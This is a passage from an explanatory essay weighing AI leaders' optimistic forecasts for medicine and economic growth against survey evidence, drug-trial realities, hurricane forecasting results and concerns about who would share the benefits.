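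His argument about medicine starts from the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring or changing living things precisely, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries depend mainly on talent, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Millions of AI scientists might therefore make such discoveries ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

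The claim about talent is the weakest part of this argument. Researchers who make one great discovery also get more money and better colleagues, which helps them make the next. Once somebody has made a discovery, it is easy to see that it could have come sooner, but nobody counts the ideas that looked just as promising and failed.

| Problem | What Amodei thinks possible within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | How it might happen |
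|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Vaccines that build on mRNA technology |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases fall by 95% or more | Drugs that stop tumours very early, and treatment fitted to each cancer's genes |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | New drugs, and better tools for measuring and altering brain activity |
| Ageing | Lifespan doubles to about 150 years | Drugs that slow ageing itself |
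| Poverty | Economies in the developing world grow by 20% a year | Better economic decisions and the spread of new technology |

Some of these figures go further than the trends Amodei cites. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. Even a century of progress in a decade would therefore miss his 95% figure, unless AI found much better treatments than the trend implies. He also points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but accepts that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected American life expectancy to reach only 95 by 2100, even with rapid AI progress.

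Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on governments, corruption and people's willingness to change. He calls 20% annual growth a "dream scenario". At that rate, income in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 per person to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. The ten-year figure is close to China's income today, as Amodei says, but only a sixth of current US income, which is about $75,000 per person.

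### Altman's gentle version, and two outside readers

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that the take-off had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He expects the changes to feel gradual, and TechRadar quotes his prediction that "we'll all get better stuff". xony's *Sam Altman on Singularity* reports his predictions that AI will be able to work out new insights by 2026 and that robots may operate in the real world by 2027. The mathematical proofs of 2026 bear out the first prediction, but it is too early to judge the second.

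To share the benefits, Altman wants developers to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His plan barely addresses what happens if superintelligence arrives long before alignment is solved. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it clearly won't be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes the essay's message as "AI is all upside", which is not quite fair, since Altman accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear.

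People outside the companies have welcomed these promises too. Losey, in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, was pleased to read about cures for depression and relief from poverty while almost everyone else was "panicking about a potential robot apocalypse". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, is more guarded. It notes that Altman is not a disinterested observer and questions whether his timeline is too optimistic and too short. Both writers were responding to essays by company leaders, so their hopes are not independent evidence that the promises will come true.

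### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of people inside an AI company with those of the public. In August 2026, 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions. The two groups largely agreed on what AI can do now but had very different expectations for 2030.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
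|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| A task now takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only US adults with jobs, and the last covers only those who use AI at work.

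The Nobel figure comes from a question about eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for that. The wording is a little odd, because very few skilled professionals ever make such a discovery. Some respondents may have been thinking of good research, and others of a once-in-a-generation breakthrough.

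The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026) gives details that affect the comparison. The polling company Morning Consult recruited the public from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled its own staff and did not weight their answers. The researchers left out the 12% to 21% of public respondents who answered "don't know" on each question. Including them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the question in late September, the figure was 44%. Coxon resigned from Anthropic between Morning Consult's two polls, but the public also heard plenty of other AI news in those weeks.

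Anthropic has a financial interest in the result because it sells AI and, when it published the survey, was preparing to sell shares whose value depends on the progress its employees predict. Many of those employees presumably own shares. They also see new models first. Many write software, which AI does unusually well, so part of the gap in expectations about people's own jobs may reflect differences in their work rather than in their optimism about AI.

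The researchers also put each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. The median implied US economic growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees. The researchers didn't ask anyone to forecast growth, so these figures depend on the model as well as the answers.

High expectations of AI included bad results as well as good ones. People who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The groups seem to reason about jobs in the same way and to disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

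### Faster desks and slower laboratories

The best current evidence on scientific progress also comes from a company that sells AI. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026). Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they spent most of that time on more research.

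Doing 40 hours of work in 33 is a speed-up of about 1.2 times, whereas Amodei's forecast requires a speed-up of 10 times. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. A seven-hour saving would then shrink to about five hours. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

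About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. A longer backlog can help, because a scientist with 20 ideas can choose the best five to test. But the number of tests still limits the number of discoveries. James Zou, who builds automated laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that machines can run only a few kinds of experiment so far, mostly in chemistry, and that anything involving animals is much harder.

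In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of the academics surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so few of them are likely to have been doubters. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

### A better forecast and a possible drug

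Hurricane forecasting is one of AI's clearest benefits so far. In early October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for south-eastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm could be luck, but on average the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones (eNCA, 2026, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*).

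An extra day of warning gives people more time to leave but does not weaken the storm, and Isaias still damaged buildings in Florida. Forecasting also suits AI unusually well. Meteorologists have decades of records to train a model on, and the National Hurricane Center can already pass on the warning. Forecasters also find out within days whether the model was right, while developers of a cancer drug have to wait years to learn whether it works.

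In medicine, AI has achieved much less. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) write in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that "rhetoric is no substitute for results." As of October, US regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that regulators should decide on in early 2027. In a trial of 259 patients (Armstrong et al., JAMA Dermatology, 2024), symptoms fell by at least three-quarters in 68% of those who took 15 milligrams a day for 12 weeks, compared with 6% of those on a placebo.

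That is a large effect, but it is unclear how much AI contributed. Nimbus discovered zasocitinib by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. Other candidates have done worse. One developer dropped its drug in the first phase of trials, and another drug failed in the second phase.

Amodei's five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives, and by his definition it hasn't yet. Present results are therefore a weak test of his forecast and don't refute it, although they do show which steps AI speeds up least.

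### Why trials take years

New drugs go through three phases of trials, for which AIAIAI.FYI gives typical figures from the US regulator.

| Phase | Patients | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the last column shows that only 6% to 7% of the drugs that enter trials come through all three phases.

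Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Suppose half of patients recover without a drug. A standard trial needs about 1,560 patients per group to show reliably that the drug raises the recovery rate to 55%, but only about 36 per group if the drug raises it to 80%. Regulators also approve strong treatments faster, and Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months. He thinks a very effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year.

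This is a good reply for diseases that progress quickly. It is much less convincing for ageing, because nobody can show in one year that a drug adds 50 years to a person's life. Amodei proposes finding reliable measures of how fast someone is ageing, but researchers would first have to prove that these predict how long people live.

AI could also help without shortening any trial. If it chose drug candidates well enough that 66% passed the second phase instead of 33%, twice as many drugs would succeed in the same time. Developers could also test many more drugs at once if they could find enough patients and doctors.

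### Who would get the benefits

New cures may not reach everyone who needs them. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis for decades, yet it still kills many people in poor countries. Amodei acknowledges this problem and writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. Some inventions, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, would be easier to deliver than today's treatments. He also points out that mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities.

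Rich countries could have a similar problem. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of over 7,300 US adults, who expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. Amodei thinks that markets and voters in rich countries would make new treatments widely available, but he considers wealth inequality a harder problem. A worker who loses her job to AI could benefit from a cheap cancer drug and still be poorer.

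The essayist James O'Sullivan objects on political grounds that promises of salvation can excuse concentrated power. If people believe a company is about to cure cancer, any law that slows it down seems to cause deaths, and the company's leaders can present their control of the technology as a public service.

Amodei's essay gives some grounds for this worry. He wants a coalition of democracies to lead in AI, block its rivals' access to advanced chips, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. This would give a few governments and companies enormous power, though he argues that it would be worse if authoritarian states had the best AI. He also sees the danger O'Sullivan describes. He dislikes hearing company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and says he usually avoids discussing AI's benefits partly because it can sound like propaganda.

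Altman's answer is to give everyone cheap access. That would spread the benefits but not the control, since the company could still set the price or withdraw the service. A defender of the companies can fairly reply that people would die if a real cure were delayed. But O'Sullivan's objection is about who should make such decisions, and it would still apply if every medical promise came true.

### Great hope and great fear together

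Amodei thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad powerful AI could be. He concentrates on the risks because he sees them as the only obstacle to a very good future. He later wrote a companion essay about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. An AI that understands biology well enough to design a vaccine against any virus might also be able to design a virus, so someone who expects AI to be more capable has reason to expect both greater benefits and greater dangers.

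Many people who do not build AI feel the same mixture. In December 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to talk with Claude users in 159 countries. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that hope and alarm existed together in the same person rather than dividing people into camps. The interviews did not include people who refuse to use AI, but they could take part in a separate survey of 51,993 Americans at about the same time. In that survey, Anthropic found that 48% put curing disease among their top three hopes for AI and 64% feared job losses, so at least 12% gave both answers.

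The fears in the interviews were often smaller and more personal than extinction. An Israeli lawyer said AI saved him time reviewing contracts, but he wondered whether he was losing the ability to read by himself.
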